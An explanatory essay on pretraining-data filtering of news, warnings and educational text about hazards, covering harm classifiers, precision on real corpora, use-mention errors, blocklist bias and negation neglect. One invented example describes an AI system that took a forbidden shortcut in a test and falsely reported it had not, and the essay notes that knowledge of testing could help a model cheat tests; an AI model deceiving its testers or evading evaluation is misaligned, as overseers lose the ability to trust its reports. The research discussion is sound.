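# News, Warnings and Educational Text About Hazards in AI Training Data

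## Why text that warns about a danger is hard to place in training data

Developers train language models mostly on text from the public web. Some of that text is about things that hurt people, such as crimes, poisons, diseases, weapons, abuse and, in recent years, AI systems that misbehave. Some of these pages are toxic text, which promotes a harm, commits it (as abuse does) or gives instructions for it. Many others are topical text, which discusses a harm without promoting it, as news reports, public warnings and lessons do.

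A developer who wants a safe model has an obvious reason to remove toxic text, but the case for removing topical text is less clear. Topical text may include operational detail, meaning specific information that would help someone carry out a harmful act, whatever the author intended. But a model can probably also learn from it how to recognise a dangerous request, refuse it sensibly, or tell a parent what to do when a child has swallowed a tablet.

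### Four documents

Four invented documents show the range.

The first is a newspaper report of an attack at a railway station. A man released a poisonous gas in the ticket hall, and eleven people went to hospital. The reporter describes the panic and quotes the outraged mayor. Far down the page, the reporter draws on evidence from the trial to name the substance and outline how the man made it.

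The second is a poison-safety leaflet that a hospital gives to new parents. It lists household products that must never be mixed, describes the symptoms of poisoning and gives an emergency number. It also describes a popular home remedy as useless and dangerous.

The third is a microbiology textbook passage on a dangerous bacterium. The author explains how the bacterium enters the body, why some strains kill more people than others, how hospital laboratories identify it and how the vaccine works. The author doesn't add a moral comment because the students don't need one.

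The fourth is a magazine article about an AI system that deceived its testers. The testers gave it a task and forbade one shortcut. The system took the shortcut and wrote in its summary that it had not, but the testers learned the truth from the logs. The journalist is plainly alarmed and explains in some detail how the test worked.

All four authors mean well, but good intentions do not separate the useful part of a document from the dangerous part. In the leaflet, the same sentence is both useful and dangerous, because nobody can tell parents which two products to keep apart without naming the products.

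### How text becomes part of a model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. The developer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and trains the model to predict each token from the ones before it. At every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training procedure computes a penalty, the loss:

loss = −log p(actual next token | all earlier tokens)

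The loss is about 0.7 (using natural logarithms) if the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of the connections inside it, to reduce the loss slightly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on general-purpose AI, developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

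The formula has no term for the author's purpose. In the station report, the tokens that name the substance count in the same way as those that express the mayor's outrage. The outrage has an effect only as context. It is part of the "earlier tokens", so the model can learn that such details tend to appear in court reports, near expressions of horror.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. A model usually learns to refuse harmful requests during post-training, which builds on whatever it learned in pretraining.

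Filtering happens before pretraining starts. A filter scores documents or single tokens and removes those above a chosen threshold. The score may come from a blocklist, which is a list of words that get a document removed or checked more closely, or from a classifier, a smaller model that estimates how harmful a text is. A strict threshold removes leaflets that warn about a danger along with recipes for causing it, and a lax one keeps both.

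Developers often combine filtering with post-training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of Beam, a language model, used automated filters to detect, remove or redact unwanted content, chiefly personal data and sexually explicit or similar material. They also trained one model for general performance and another on safety data, then merged what the two had learned. Both models started from the same pretrained checkpoint (a saved copy of the base model), so they inherited whatever it had picked up in pretraining. Filters tailored to individual harms are planned for future Beam models. As of November 2026, the developers had not yet built the kind of filter that would have to classify the station report.

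In unlearning, which comes last, the developer changes a trained model so that it loses, or stops showing, particular knowledge. This requires two collections of text: a forget set, whose content the developer wants gone, and a retain set, on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. The poison leaflet is already hard to assign to a set, because there are reasons to put it in each.

A developer could skip filtering and unlearning, and rely on post-training to keep dangerous knowledge from users. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) advises against this, though it concedes that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, which has both good and harmful applications. With such information, developers care about which abilities reach the user, but a filter acts on what the model knows. A doctor and a poisoner may need the same fact, and deleting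 it withholds it from both. The paper still considers filtering safer, because safeguards added in post-training are not yet robust.

### Knowledge, belief and disposition

A document can teach a model knowledge (how something works), belief (that a claim is true) and disposition (how an AI behaves). The author's disapproval affects each one differently, and much confusion about warnings comes from failing to distinguish the three.

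A warning's disapproval has almost no effect on the knowledge a model gains from it. If the warning contains a recipe, the loss falls as the model gets better at predicting that recipe. The specificity of the text does matter. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) distinguishes data hazards, which lie in specific data such as a blueprint, from idea hazards, which lie in a general idea that creates risk even without the details. The station report may contain both. An editor who cut the sketch of the method would remove the data hazard but leave the idea hazard.

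There is some evidence that knowledge is also the easiest of the three to keep out. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data, and the resulting models lacked the hazardous knowledge and resisted later tampering. Earlier filtering of toxic text had not protected as durably against toxic output or attempts to comply with harmful requests. *Deep Ignorance* hypothesizes that the results differ because knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of documents. If so, a single well-informed news report or textbook chapter could matter a good deal, since a filter that removes manuals but keeps journalism may leave one of the few remaining sources in place.

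The leaflet describes the home remedy as useless, and a careful reader will come away believing that. A model may not, because models fine-tuned on documents labelled false often come to treat the content as true, a finding known as negation neglect. A model that took the remedy for a real one would give bad first-aid advice to people who had asked for help in good faith, which is a different failure from leaking a recipe. Bostrom's typology does not cover this case, because he restricts it to harm from true information.

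Disposition is the hardest to predict. The magazine journalist condemns the AI system that deceived its testers, but the article still adds to the descriptions of AI behaviour used to train a model that will later have to act as an AI system. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such descriptions matter by pretraining models of 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI behaviour. The models were misaligned notably more often when trained on a larger share of synthetic documents about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions. Raising the share of documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened both effects without removing them. The study compared descriptions of good and bad AI behaviour, so it doesn't show how much an author's condemnation of the bad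 behaviour would help.

Humans face a similar risk, which Bostrom calls role model hazard. Exposure to a bad role model can corrupt people, he writes, even when they know the model is bad and would rather not be influenced. His example is the "Werther effect", named after the suicides that followed Goethe's 1774 novel. He also cites studies linking press coverage of prominent suicides to later imitation, and a report can serve as a template even when the journalist does not approve of the death.

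However, *Deep Ignorance* discusses earlier experiments in which harmful training data sometimes led to safer models, and some researchers concluded that censoring the data is the wrong way to make models safe. A model trained without examples of abuse may be poor at recognising it. So a developer may have equally good reasons to delete a passage, because of the knowledge in it, and to keep it, because it could help the model behave more safely.

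The magazine article combines the two. It describes the deceptive system's behaviour and how the testers caught it, and a model that knows how tests work may be better able to evade them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* treats filtering for dangerous capabilities and filtering for misalignment as related but separate projects. Under misalignment, it lists both stories of misbehaving AI and information about how people monitor and test models.

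### Warnings that spread what they warn against

People worried about the side effects of warnings long before anyone trained a language model. Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for the risk that comes from merely drawing attention to a potent idea or piece of data, even one that is already public. He argues that someone who wants to do harm must search through countless possible methods without knowing which would work best, and that experts who openly discuss their society's worst vulnerabilities shorten that search. In his hypothetical example, an adversary who sees public debate concentrate on defence against viral attack may conclude that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives. He does not recommend silence as a simple cure, because clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire. An adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is worth having.

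On 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second most senior leader, wrote to Muhammad Atif, the head of its military committee, about biological and chemical weapons. Despite the danger of these weapons, he wrote, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He explained that the enemy had done this by repeatedly voicing concern about how easy they were to produce. The message was among the files on two computers that the journalist Alan Cullison bought in Kabul after the American-led military operations in Afghanistan began in 2001. The seller claimed that the computers came from Atif's office. *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (Pita and Gunaratna, 2009) quotes the message from Cullison's 2004 article in *The Atlantic*.

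Accounts differ on how much weight to give that sentence. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) states flatly that American concern over bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its programme. Pita and Gunaratna more cautiously suggest that al-Zawahiri may have had in mind a television appearance of November 1997, in which the US defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar to show how little anthrax could kill half of Washington. They also report that George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead traced the group's interest to the Aum Shinrikyo cult's nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The message is good evidence of what al-Zawahiri believed had caught his attention, but weaker evidence that the group would otherwise have left such weapons alone.

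Attention also did not make the group competent. The programme began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist failed to obtain a dangerous strain, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him. A second phase ended in disarray when the group had to abandon its laboratory in October 2001. The warnings had given the group a direction, but it still lacked the knowledge. Al-Zawahiri was looking for that knowledge in the open literature, and in his message he passed on references to scientific journals and books, which are closer to the textbook passage than to the station report.

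Lewis and colleagues add an older example in which the disapproval itself was informative. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took this as a sign that they thought the weapons useful, and then developed and used its own in the Second World War.

The concern with a language model is that a user could ask which methods of attack experts fear most, and a model trained on thousands of warnings may be able to answer even if it has learned no recipes. Removing operational detail would not prevent this, because the ranking of dangers comes from the warnings as a whole. The seriousness of the problem depends on what the same person could find with a search engine, and the al-Qaeda case suggests that the ranking alone does not help an attacker much.

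### The decision

A developer with these documents in hand has six options. For the poison leaflet they would work out as follows.

- Keep it. The model learns everything in it, and the developer relies on post-training to control what users can get out.
- Delete it. The dangerous combination goes, and so do the symptoms and the emergency number.
- Mask part of it. The developer blanks out the names of the two products, or uses loss masking, in which the model reads those tokens but gets no training in predicting them.
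- Rewrite it. An editor or another model produces a version that keeps the advice and drops the operational detail.
- Tag it. The developer attaches a label stating what kind of text it is, in the hope that the model will learn to treat it accordingly.
- Unlearn it. The leaflet stays in the training data, and the developer tries to remove the hazardous part from the finished model.

According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a developer who filtered dual-use material out of a model's training data could later train it back in fairly efficiently, while an adversary would need considerable resources to do the same.

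Lewis and colleagues propose that biologists deciding what to publish should disclose information in the way that most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. This standard fits the choice of training data fairly well. They doubt that anyone can draw a clear line between safe and hazardous biology, so they ask how much a piece of information adds to what is already widely available, and how many other necessary pieces are still missing. Both tests are harder to apply to training data because the model learns from the whole collection, and a passage that looks harmless alone may supply the piece that the other documents lack.

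Lewis and colleagues also describe a human precedent for masking. In 2013 researchers reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They published their papers but, with the journal's agreement, withheld the gene sequence until someone had developed a treatment. This kept the sequence from potential attackers, but it also severely limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. When other groups did receive samples of the organism, their results contradicted the original claims about how different the sequence was and whether existing antitoxins worked. Lewis and colleagues take the episode as a sign that too much caution can make it harder to find out how large a risk is.

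## Labelling and scoring the documents

No developer can read billions of pages and choose one of the six options for each. Instead, someone writes a labelling rule, people apply it to a sample, and a classifier extends their judgements to the rest of the corpus. Mistakes occur at every stage, and many of them affect news, warnings and lessons, because these share most of their vocabulary with the text the developer wants to remove.

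### A rule with two questions

A useful rule is to judge each document by whether it promotes the harm and how much operational detail it gives. Coaching someone who wants to commit the harm counts as promotion, even in a flat, technical tone. Detail can range from a general account of an event to instructions that a reader could follow.

The grid below places the four invented documents, with three toxic texts for comparison.

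| | Little detail | Some detail | Much detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes the harm | A post praising the station attacker | A forum thread in which admirers compare methods | A manual for repeating the attack |
| Discusses the harm without promoting it | Textbook passage | Poison leaflet; article on the deceptive AI system | Station report |

The station report belongs on the right because it names the substance and outlines the method. The leaflet names two products that react dangerously together, but the bottles probably carry the same warning, so it adds little to what anyone can find. The textbook passage explains why some strains kill more people than others, which is general biology rather than a procedure. If it went on to describe how a laboratory could alter a strain, it would move to the right even if its tone stayed the same. The magazine article is the hardest to place because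 its details about how the testers caught the system wouldn't help a poisoner but might help a later AI system cheat on a test.

All four documents are in the bottom row. A classifier that scored only promotion would keep them all, including the report that contains the method, but scoring only detail would place that report close to the manual.

The type of harm determines which answer should count for more. An insult does harm when someone aims it at a person, and a court reporter who quotes it is not attacking anyone. Propaganda works by persuading, and a historian who reprints a poster to criticise it is working against it. For these harms, toxic and topical texts use much the same words but differ in the author's purpose. Purpose is therefore the natural thing to label, even though a model trained on condemned material does not always learn the condemnation.

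For documents about weapons, the label should depend on the technical detail rather than the author's attitude, because a production method works whatever its author thought of it. A sober review article might help someone make a biological weapon, but an essay that praises plague and contains no biology would not. *Deep Ignorance* draws the same distinction when it contrasts filtering for knowledge with filtering for toxicity.

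A developer who stores both answers for each page can set a different policy for each harm. The station report could pass the policies on hatred and violence but still go to an editor because of the chemistry in it. With a single harm score, the developer could not treat these harms separately.

Neither question is easy to answer in practice. Authors can fake disapproval, for instance by putting "for educational purposes only" above a set of instructions, so labellers have to judge a text by its content rather than its disclaimers. Judging detail takes expertise, and a labeller without training in microbiology may miss the danger in a passage that would alarm a specialist.

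### Safe, topical and toxic pages

Most filters in use have only two labels, harmful and harmless. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) added a middle one. Their scheme labels each web page as safe, topical or toxic for each of five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm (such as misinformation), sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. Under hate and violence, news of a riot is topical and a page endorsing terrorism is toxic. Under self-inflicted harm, clinical guidelines on eating disorders are topical and a community that encourages anorexia is toxic.

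The scheme labels documents mostly by their purpose. Detail is considered only in the toxic category, where the examples include guides to financial fraud. Tutorials on ethical hacking (breaking into systems with permission, to test them) count as topical. Under these definitions the station report would be topical however much chemistry it contained, so the scheme suits abuse and propaganda but is a poor fit for weapons knowledge.

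To test classifiers against human judgement, Mendu and colleagues began with a million random pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They ran a deliberately over-inclusive prompt on GPT-4 Omni, an OpenAI model, which cut the million to about 50,000 candidates. From these they drew a sample spread across topics and added some unrelated pages, for a total of 491. Two in-house experts, each with more than five years of experience, labelled every page independently and then discussed their disagreements to refine the guidelines. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is fairly high, but the experts still labelled some pages differently despite working from a written scheme, and no classifier can agree with both of them on those pages.

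They then used a more careful prompt, called TTP (Topical and Toxic Prompt), to label three million pages, one million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. C4 and FineWeb are pretraining corpora made by filtering Common Crawl.

| Corpus | Toxic, all harms | Topical, all harms | Toxic, hate and violence | Topical, hate and violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
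| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.3% | 3.5% |

Cleaning a corpus seems to increase its share of news, health and legal text, because quality filters throw out the many shopping pages found in Common Crawl. Keyword filters also reduce pornography. Toxic sexual pages make up 2.2% of Common Crawl but only 0.5% of C4. The filters do much less to reduce other harmful content, and toxic pages on self-harm make up 1.6% of FineWeb, compared with 0.9% of Common Crawl.

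In C4, topical pages outnumber toxic ones by about three to one. For hate and violence the ratio is about nine to one, so a classifier that mislabels only a small share of news reports as propaganda will still mislabel a large number of them.

These percentages are based on labels from the prompt, not from the experts, and small errors could distort them. If 1% of C4's safe pages were mislabelled as toxic, they would make up almost half of the measured 2.1%. The study also covers only English.

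### What the scores measure

Three numbers describe how well a classifier finds toxic pages:

precision = toxic pages flagged / all pages flagged

recall = toxic pages flagged / all toxic pages

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Low precision means that the filter deletes many pages it should have kept, and low recall means that it misses many it should have caught. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is high only if both are. It gives precision and recall equal weight, but a developer may care more about one of them. A developer filtering out weapons knowledge might accept low precision to get high recall, while one trying to preserve medical advice might prefer the opposite.

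Mendu and colleagues compared TTP with HarmFormer, a small model they trained to imitate it, and with Perspective API, a service from Google's sister company Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity. The scores below are for toxic pages, with all harms combined.

| Classifier | Test set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTP | 491 expert-labelled pages | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Perspective | 491 expert-labelled pages | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
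| HarmFormer | Pages with labels from TTP | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| TTP | OpenAI's moderation test set | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| HarmFormer | OpenAI's moderation test set | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Perspective | OpenAI's moderation test set | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

Perspective missed about half of the toxic pages. Its makers trained it mainly on hateful and sexual comments, not on long pages about fraud or false cures. The researchers also had to split each page into 500-character pieces and take the highest score. TTP's accuracy depends on the model that runs it, because the researchers tuned the prompt's wording for GPT-4 Omni. The same prompt reached an F1 of 0.64 on Gemini 2 Flash but only 0.06 on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1.

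HarmFormer has 149 million parameters, which makes it small enough to run on a whole corpus. It reads up to 1,024 tokens of a page and assigns one of the three labels for each of the five harms. Its F1 of 0.85 is not comparable to TTP's 0.83, because it measures agreement with TTP, while TTP's F1 measures agreement with experts. HarmFormer's score therefore counts labels as correct when they repeat TTP's errors.

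HarmFormer's F1 also varies widely by category. It is 0.91 for sexual content, 0.88 for self-inflicted harm, 0.76 for illegal activities, 0.61 for ideological harm and 0.51 for hate and violence, where its precision is 0.59 and its recall 0.44. Pornography has a distinctive vocabulary and few news reports resemble it, but an article about a hate crime has to describe the crime and often quotes the criminal.

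Most of HarmFormer's false positives were what Mendu and colleagues call reporting pages, ordinary journalism that recounts an incident or a hateful statement without justifying it. TTP also had the most trouble with these pages, and its F1 on hate and violence was 0.67. Some of HarmFormer's apparent errors may therefore be errors in the labels it had to match.

Topical text can also lead a model to produce toxic text. The same researchers took 10,376 snippets from their labelled pages, cut each one off at a point likely to provoke a toxic continuation, and had six base models complete them. About 76% of the completions were toxic when the opening was toxic, and about 12% when it was safe or topical. The researchers chose the cut-off points to provoke toxic text and used TTP to judge the completions, so these rates are not estimates of how often models produce toxic text in normal use.

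### Use and mention

Philosophers distinguish between using a word, which is saying something with it, and mentioning it, which is talking about the word or about somebody else's saying it. A reporter who quotes a bigot is mentioning the bigot's words. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could tell the two apart. They paired 1,826 hateful or false claims with counterspeech, meaning replies that oppose such claims. On average, the replies repeated a run of between three and four words from the original claim.

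One task was to decide whether a text used harmful language or only mentioned it. GPT-4, the best model tested, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. It made the opposite mistake only about 4% of the time. The hate speech sample was small, so the 20% figure has a margin of error of almost nine percentage points either way.

The other task, deciding whether a text is hate speech or misinformation, was closer to what a filter does. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 9% of the counterspeech against hate and 10% of the counterspeech against misinformation. Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20% of the replies to hate. A widely used fake-news classifier flagged 98% of the replies to misinformation, which means it was detecting little besides the subject. Errors on the two tasks were connected, as GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 16% of the replies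 it had mistaken for use, compared with 5% of those it had correctly recognised as mention.

Several features of the text made errors more likely. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12% of the replies defending Jewish people but under 1% of those defending migrants. Errors were common in replies about vaccines that contained words such as "mRNA" and "gene". Models misclassified 25% of the replies to misinformation that contained quotation marks and 10% of those that didn't, although quotation marks usually show that a writer is reporting someone else's words. Models made fewer mistakes when the writer expressed strong disapproval with words like "fake", "lying" or "misleading".

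That last result is a problem for journalism and teaching. A reporter quotes other people in a neutral tone, and the textbook author in the earlier example adds no moral comment at all. A filter that takes strong disapproval as the sign that a document is harmless will make the most mistakes on sober accounts like these and the fewest on angry rebuttals.

Gligorić and colleagues also tested a prompt that defined use and mention, explained that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, gave worked examples and told the model to reason step by step. With this prompt, GPT-4's false-alarm rate on counterspeech fell from 8.9% to 1.6% for hate speech and from 10.2% to 4.2% for misinformation. It detected slightly less of the real hate speech (78%, down from 80%) and the real misinformation (90%, down from 92%). The researchers warn that people could exploit the leniency by disguising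 abuse as a reply to abuse.

### Newer systems

GPT-4 is several generations old, so these error rates are out of date, but the pattern has persisted. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services, from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Jigsaw, with five million queries. All five flagged too much counterspeech, too many reclaimed slurs (words that a group has taken over from its abusers) and too much material about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed hate speech that avoided the obvious words. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

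*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) provides a sharper test, using pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English written in Latin letters. The sentences in a pair share a subject and, in the core pairs, the same slur, but only one is misogynistic. In the running example, one sentence reports that someone called a woman the slur, and the other says that calling a woman the slur is wrong. A classifier gets credit for a pair only if it labels both sentences correctly. On the core pairs, the best of five simple classifiers labelled 93% of single sentences correctly but only 82% of pairs. A frontier language model labelled everything correctly, but its score is an upper limit because the model had helped to write the test and the sentences were short and formulaic.

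A labelling rule can also go wrong before any classifier is involved. In the running example, the sentence that counts as misogynistic could be a plain report. The frontier model itself marked two of the sentence patterns in that category as borderline because they reported a slur without condemning it. A rule that exempts only condemnation labels neutral reporting as abuse.

Yadav and Bhardwaj found another problem in an existing collection of 500 comments, whose makers had replaced offensive words with placeholders. The placeholders appeared only in the misogynistic comments, so a rule that checked only for placeholders scored 100%. A developer who redacts dangerous terms before labelling could accidentally train a classifier to detect the redactions.

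A better prompt may not always fix such errors. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, gave eight language models and moderation systems 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs, and compared their judgements with those of people from the communities concerned. No system reliably agreed with the community members, and all did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed. Adding explicit definitions to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. This task differs from the one that Gligorić and her colleagues improved with prompting, where the text usually contains some sign that words are being quoted. Whether a slur is reclaimed depends on who is speaking, which a web page often doesn't reveal.

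The models in this audit, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are also well behind the best of late 2026, which may do better. But a developer with trillions of tokens to label is unlikely to run the strongest model on every page. Developers usually use a large model to label a sample and then train a small one on those labels, as was done for HarmFormer. The weaknesses of small classifiers will therefore matter for some time. Perspective is an exception, because its operators will close it on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

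### Whose text the filters remove

A blocklist is the crudest filter because it leaves both questions unanswered. C4 excludes every page that contained even one word from a list originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus without this filter to see what it had removed. They grouped 100,000 of the deleted pages by topic and found that only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups consisted of scientific, medical, legal and political pages.

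The blocklist reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, or by about 8%, but from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, or by about 21%. The deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as the ones that stayed. A rule that acts on a single word is more likely to delete long documents, such as textbook chapters, court judgments and investigative reports, because they have more chances to contain the word.

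Dodge and colleagues also used a statistical model to sort pages by variety of English. They found that the blocklist had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity, and some of them discussed non-explicit subjects such as marriage law. The researchers recommend against using blocklists on web text at all.

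Newer corpora also contain little African American English. Deas et al. (2025) found that it made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in 12 open pretraining corpora. Filtering is only one possible reason for the low share.

Classifiers avoid some of the faults of word lists but have their own. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, read 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones describe their filters in very general terms or not at all. They then ran seven filters on samples of Common Crawl from August 2024 and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. The word list from C4 removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Each of the five filters that look for harmful language (two word lists and three classifiers) removed mentions of a group of women at the highest rate, although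 with Perspective the difference was tiny (0.13% against 0.11%).

This is partly because pornographic actors were the largest occupational group among the Western women whose mentions were removed. The developer may have wanted to remove those sentences, but doing so changes the overall picture of women in the corpus, and a precision score does not measure that change.

The filters also differed in what they flagged as harmful. A second classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that the first had flagged. The most frequent matches for one word list were "slave", "married to" and "blacks", which suggests that it was removing history and biography along with racism. Quality filters, which keep pages that resemble Wikipedia or other approved sources, were no substitute for harm filters. The one modelled on Wikipedia discarded 15% of the sentences but kept at least 90% of those that the other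 filters had flagged as harmful. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that choosing a filter means choosing which harms to address and which to overlook.

### Why precision falls on a real corpus

A classifier's precision depends on both the classifier and the proportion of toxic pages in the data. Test sets usually contain a high proportion of toxic pages, because a random sample would contain too few for a useful measurement. HarmFormer's training and test sets, for example, leave out most of the safe pages. Toxic pages make up a much smaller share of a real corpus, and a short calculation gives the effect on precision.

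A million pages with the proportions that Mendu and her colleagues found in C4 would include about 21,000 toxic pages, 68,000 topical ones and 911,000 safe ones. Suppose a classifier flags 81% of the toxic pages, 10% of the topical ones and 0.1% of the safe ones, and the developer deletes whatever it flags.

| Kind of page | Pages | Share flagged | Pages deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 21,000 | 81% | 17,010 |
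| Topical | 68,000 | 10% | 6,800 |
| Safe | 911,000 | 0.1% | 911 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 24,721 |

The developer deletes 24,721 pages, of which 17,010 are toxic, so precision is about 69%. Topical pages make up 27.5% of the deletions. If the classifier flagged 30% of the topical pages instead of 10%, the developer would delete 20,400 of them and precision would fall to about 44%. The filter would then remove more news, warnings and lessons than toxic text.

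The proportions of toxic and topical pages are measurements and have the weaknesses already described. The 81% is HarmFormer's recall on its own test set. The 10%, 30% and 0.1% are assumptions, because the published scores don't include separate error rates for topical and safe pages.

On a balanced test set with 1,000 pages of each kind, the classifier from the table would flag 810 toxic pages, 100 topical ones and 1 safe one. Its precision would be 810 / 911, or 89%, almost exactly HarmFormer's published 0.88. So a classifier with a published precision of 88% could easily have a precision below 70% on C4 without classifying any individual page differently. The proportions of each kind of page don't affect recall, which is measured only on toxic pages, but recall will change if the toxic pages in the corpus are of a different sort from those in the test.

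The result is worse for hate and violence alone. A million C4 pages contain about 3,000 toxic and 28,000 topical pages in that category. With HarmFormer's recall of 0.44, the filter catches 1,320 of the toxic pages. If it also flags 10% of the topical pages, it deletes 2,800 of them, about two pages of reporting and education for each page of propaganda or abuse.

Measurements on social media show the same effect. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets sampled to represent a full day on Twitter in eight languages. Only 0.29% were hateful. No classifier had both high precision and high recall at any threshold, and GPT-5.1, a much newer model than GPT-4, reached high recall only with very low precision. Most of the false alarms were tweets that were offensive but not hateful, and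 some were tweets that quoted or mentioned hatred. Classifiers may do better on web pages, which give them more context than tweets do.

The scores were still useful for ranking. Across languages, about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Taking the averages at face value, a million tweets would contain 2,900 hateful ones, and 1,450 of them would be among the 32,000 with the highest scores. That is about one in 22, far too few to justify deleting the whole group but enough to justify human review, which Tonneau and colleagues recommend. A developer could likewise have people review the highest-scoring pages of a corpus, or pass them to a slower and better model that answers both labelling questions.

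*Apertus* (2025), a technical report on an open multilingual model, describes toxicity classifiers for nine languages. The developers trained them on sets that were half toxic and half not, and chose the version that was most accurate on a validation set with the same balance. They then removed the 5% of documents in each language with the highest scores. A fixed cut limits precision when it removes more pages than are toxic. If 3.9% of English FineWeb pages are toxic, as Mendu and her colleagues estimate, then even with a perfect ranking, more than a fifth of the removed pages would not be toxic. These pages would presumably be topical. The two projects may define toxicity differently, so this limit is approximate.

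A developer can measure precision by having people label a random sample of the pages that the filter would delete. A sample of 500 pages would give the precision in the example to within about four percentage points, and the labellers could also record how many of the mistakes are news, how many are medicine and how many contain operational detail. Checking recall takes much more labelling. In the example, the filter misses 3,990 toxic pages among the roughly 975,000 it keeps, so labellers would have to read about 24,000 of the kept pages to find a hundred toxic ones.

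## What models learn from text that calls a claim false or a behaviour wrong

A developer who chooses to train a model on a page about a hazard usually hopes the model will learn the author's disapproval along with the facts. Whether it does depends heavily on how the author worded the disapproval.

### Six invented claims

In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tested this with six invented claims. These included claims that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming, that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015, and that a fictional man named Brennan Holloway works as a dentist.

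For each claim, the researchers generated about 10,000 varied synthetic documents written as if the claim were true. In some of them, forum users argue about whether Sheeran should have spent £4 million on a training facility. The researchers then added several sentences before and after each document to say that the claim was entirely untrue and that nobody should believe it. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large Chinese open-weight model, on the documents for each claim, then asked each copy 50 questions about its claim. These included open-ended questions, fill-in-the-blank questions, and questions designed to test whether the model had only learned to repeat the claim.

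Before training, the model treated the claims as true 2.5% of the time. Training on the documents with warnings raised this to 88.6%, and training on the same documents without warnings raised it to 92.4%, so the warnings removed only about 4% of the effect. The model could take the warnings into account when the researchers put the labelled documents in its prompt instead of training on them, and it then treated the claims as true only 15.3% of the time.

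GPT-4.1, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller Qwen model also showed negation neglect. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, reproduced it on the even smaller Qwen3-8B. After training on the Sheeran documents, that model rejected the claim in 22% of its answers, whether or not the documents were labelled. Penman also wrote new documents about 24 invented novelists. The model treated the novelists as fictional about 1% of the time, with or without labels. The replication is only partly independent, because the Sheeran documents came from the original study.

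Humans have a related weakness. They become somewhat more likely to believe a statement after seeing it repeatedly, but as far as Mayne and colleagues know, warnings like theirs cancel that effect in people.

### Where the denial stands

The researchers then varied how the documents denied the claim. The examples in the table are shortened.

| Form of denial | Example | Belief after training |
|---|---|---|
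| None | Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres. | 92.4% |
| Warning before and after the document | The story below is untrue. Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres. | 88.6% |
| Warning before and after every sentence that mentions the claim | The next sentence is false. Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres. The last sentence was false. | About the same |
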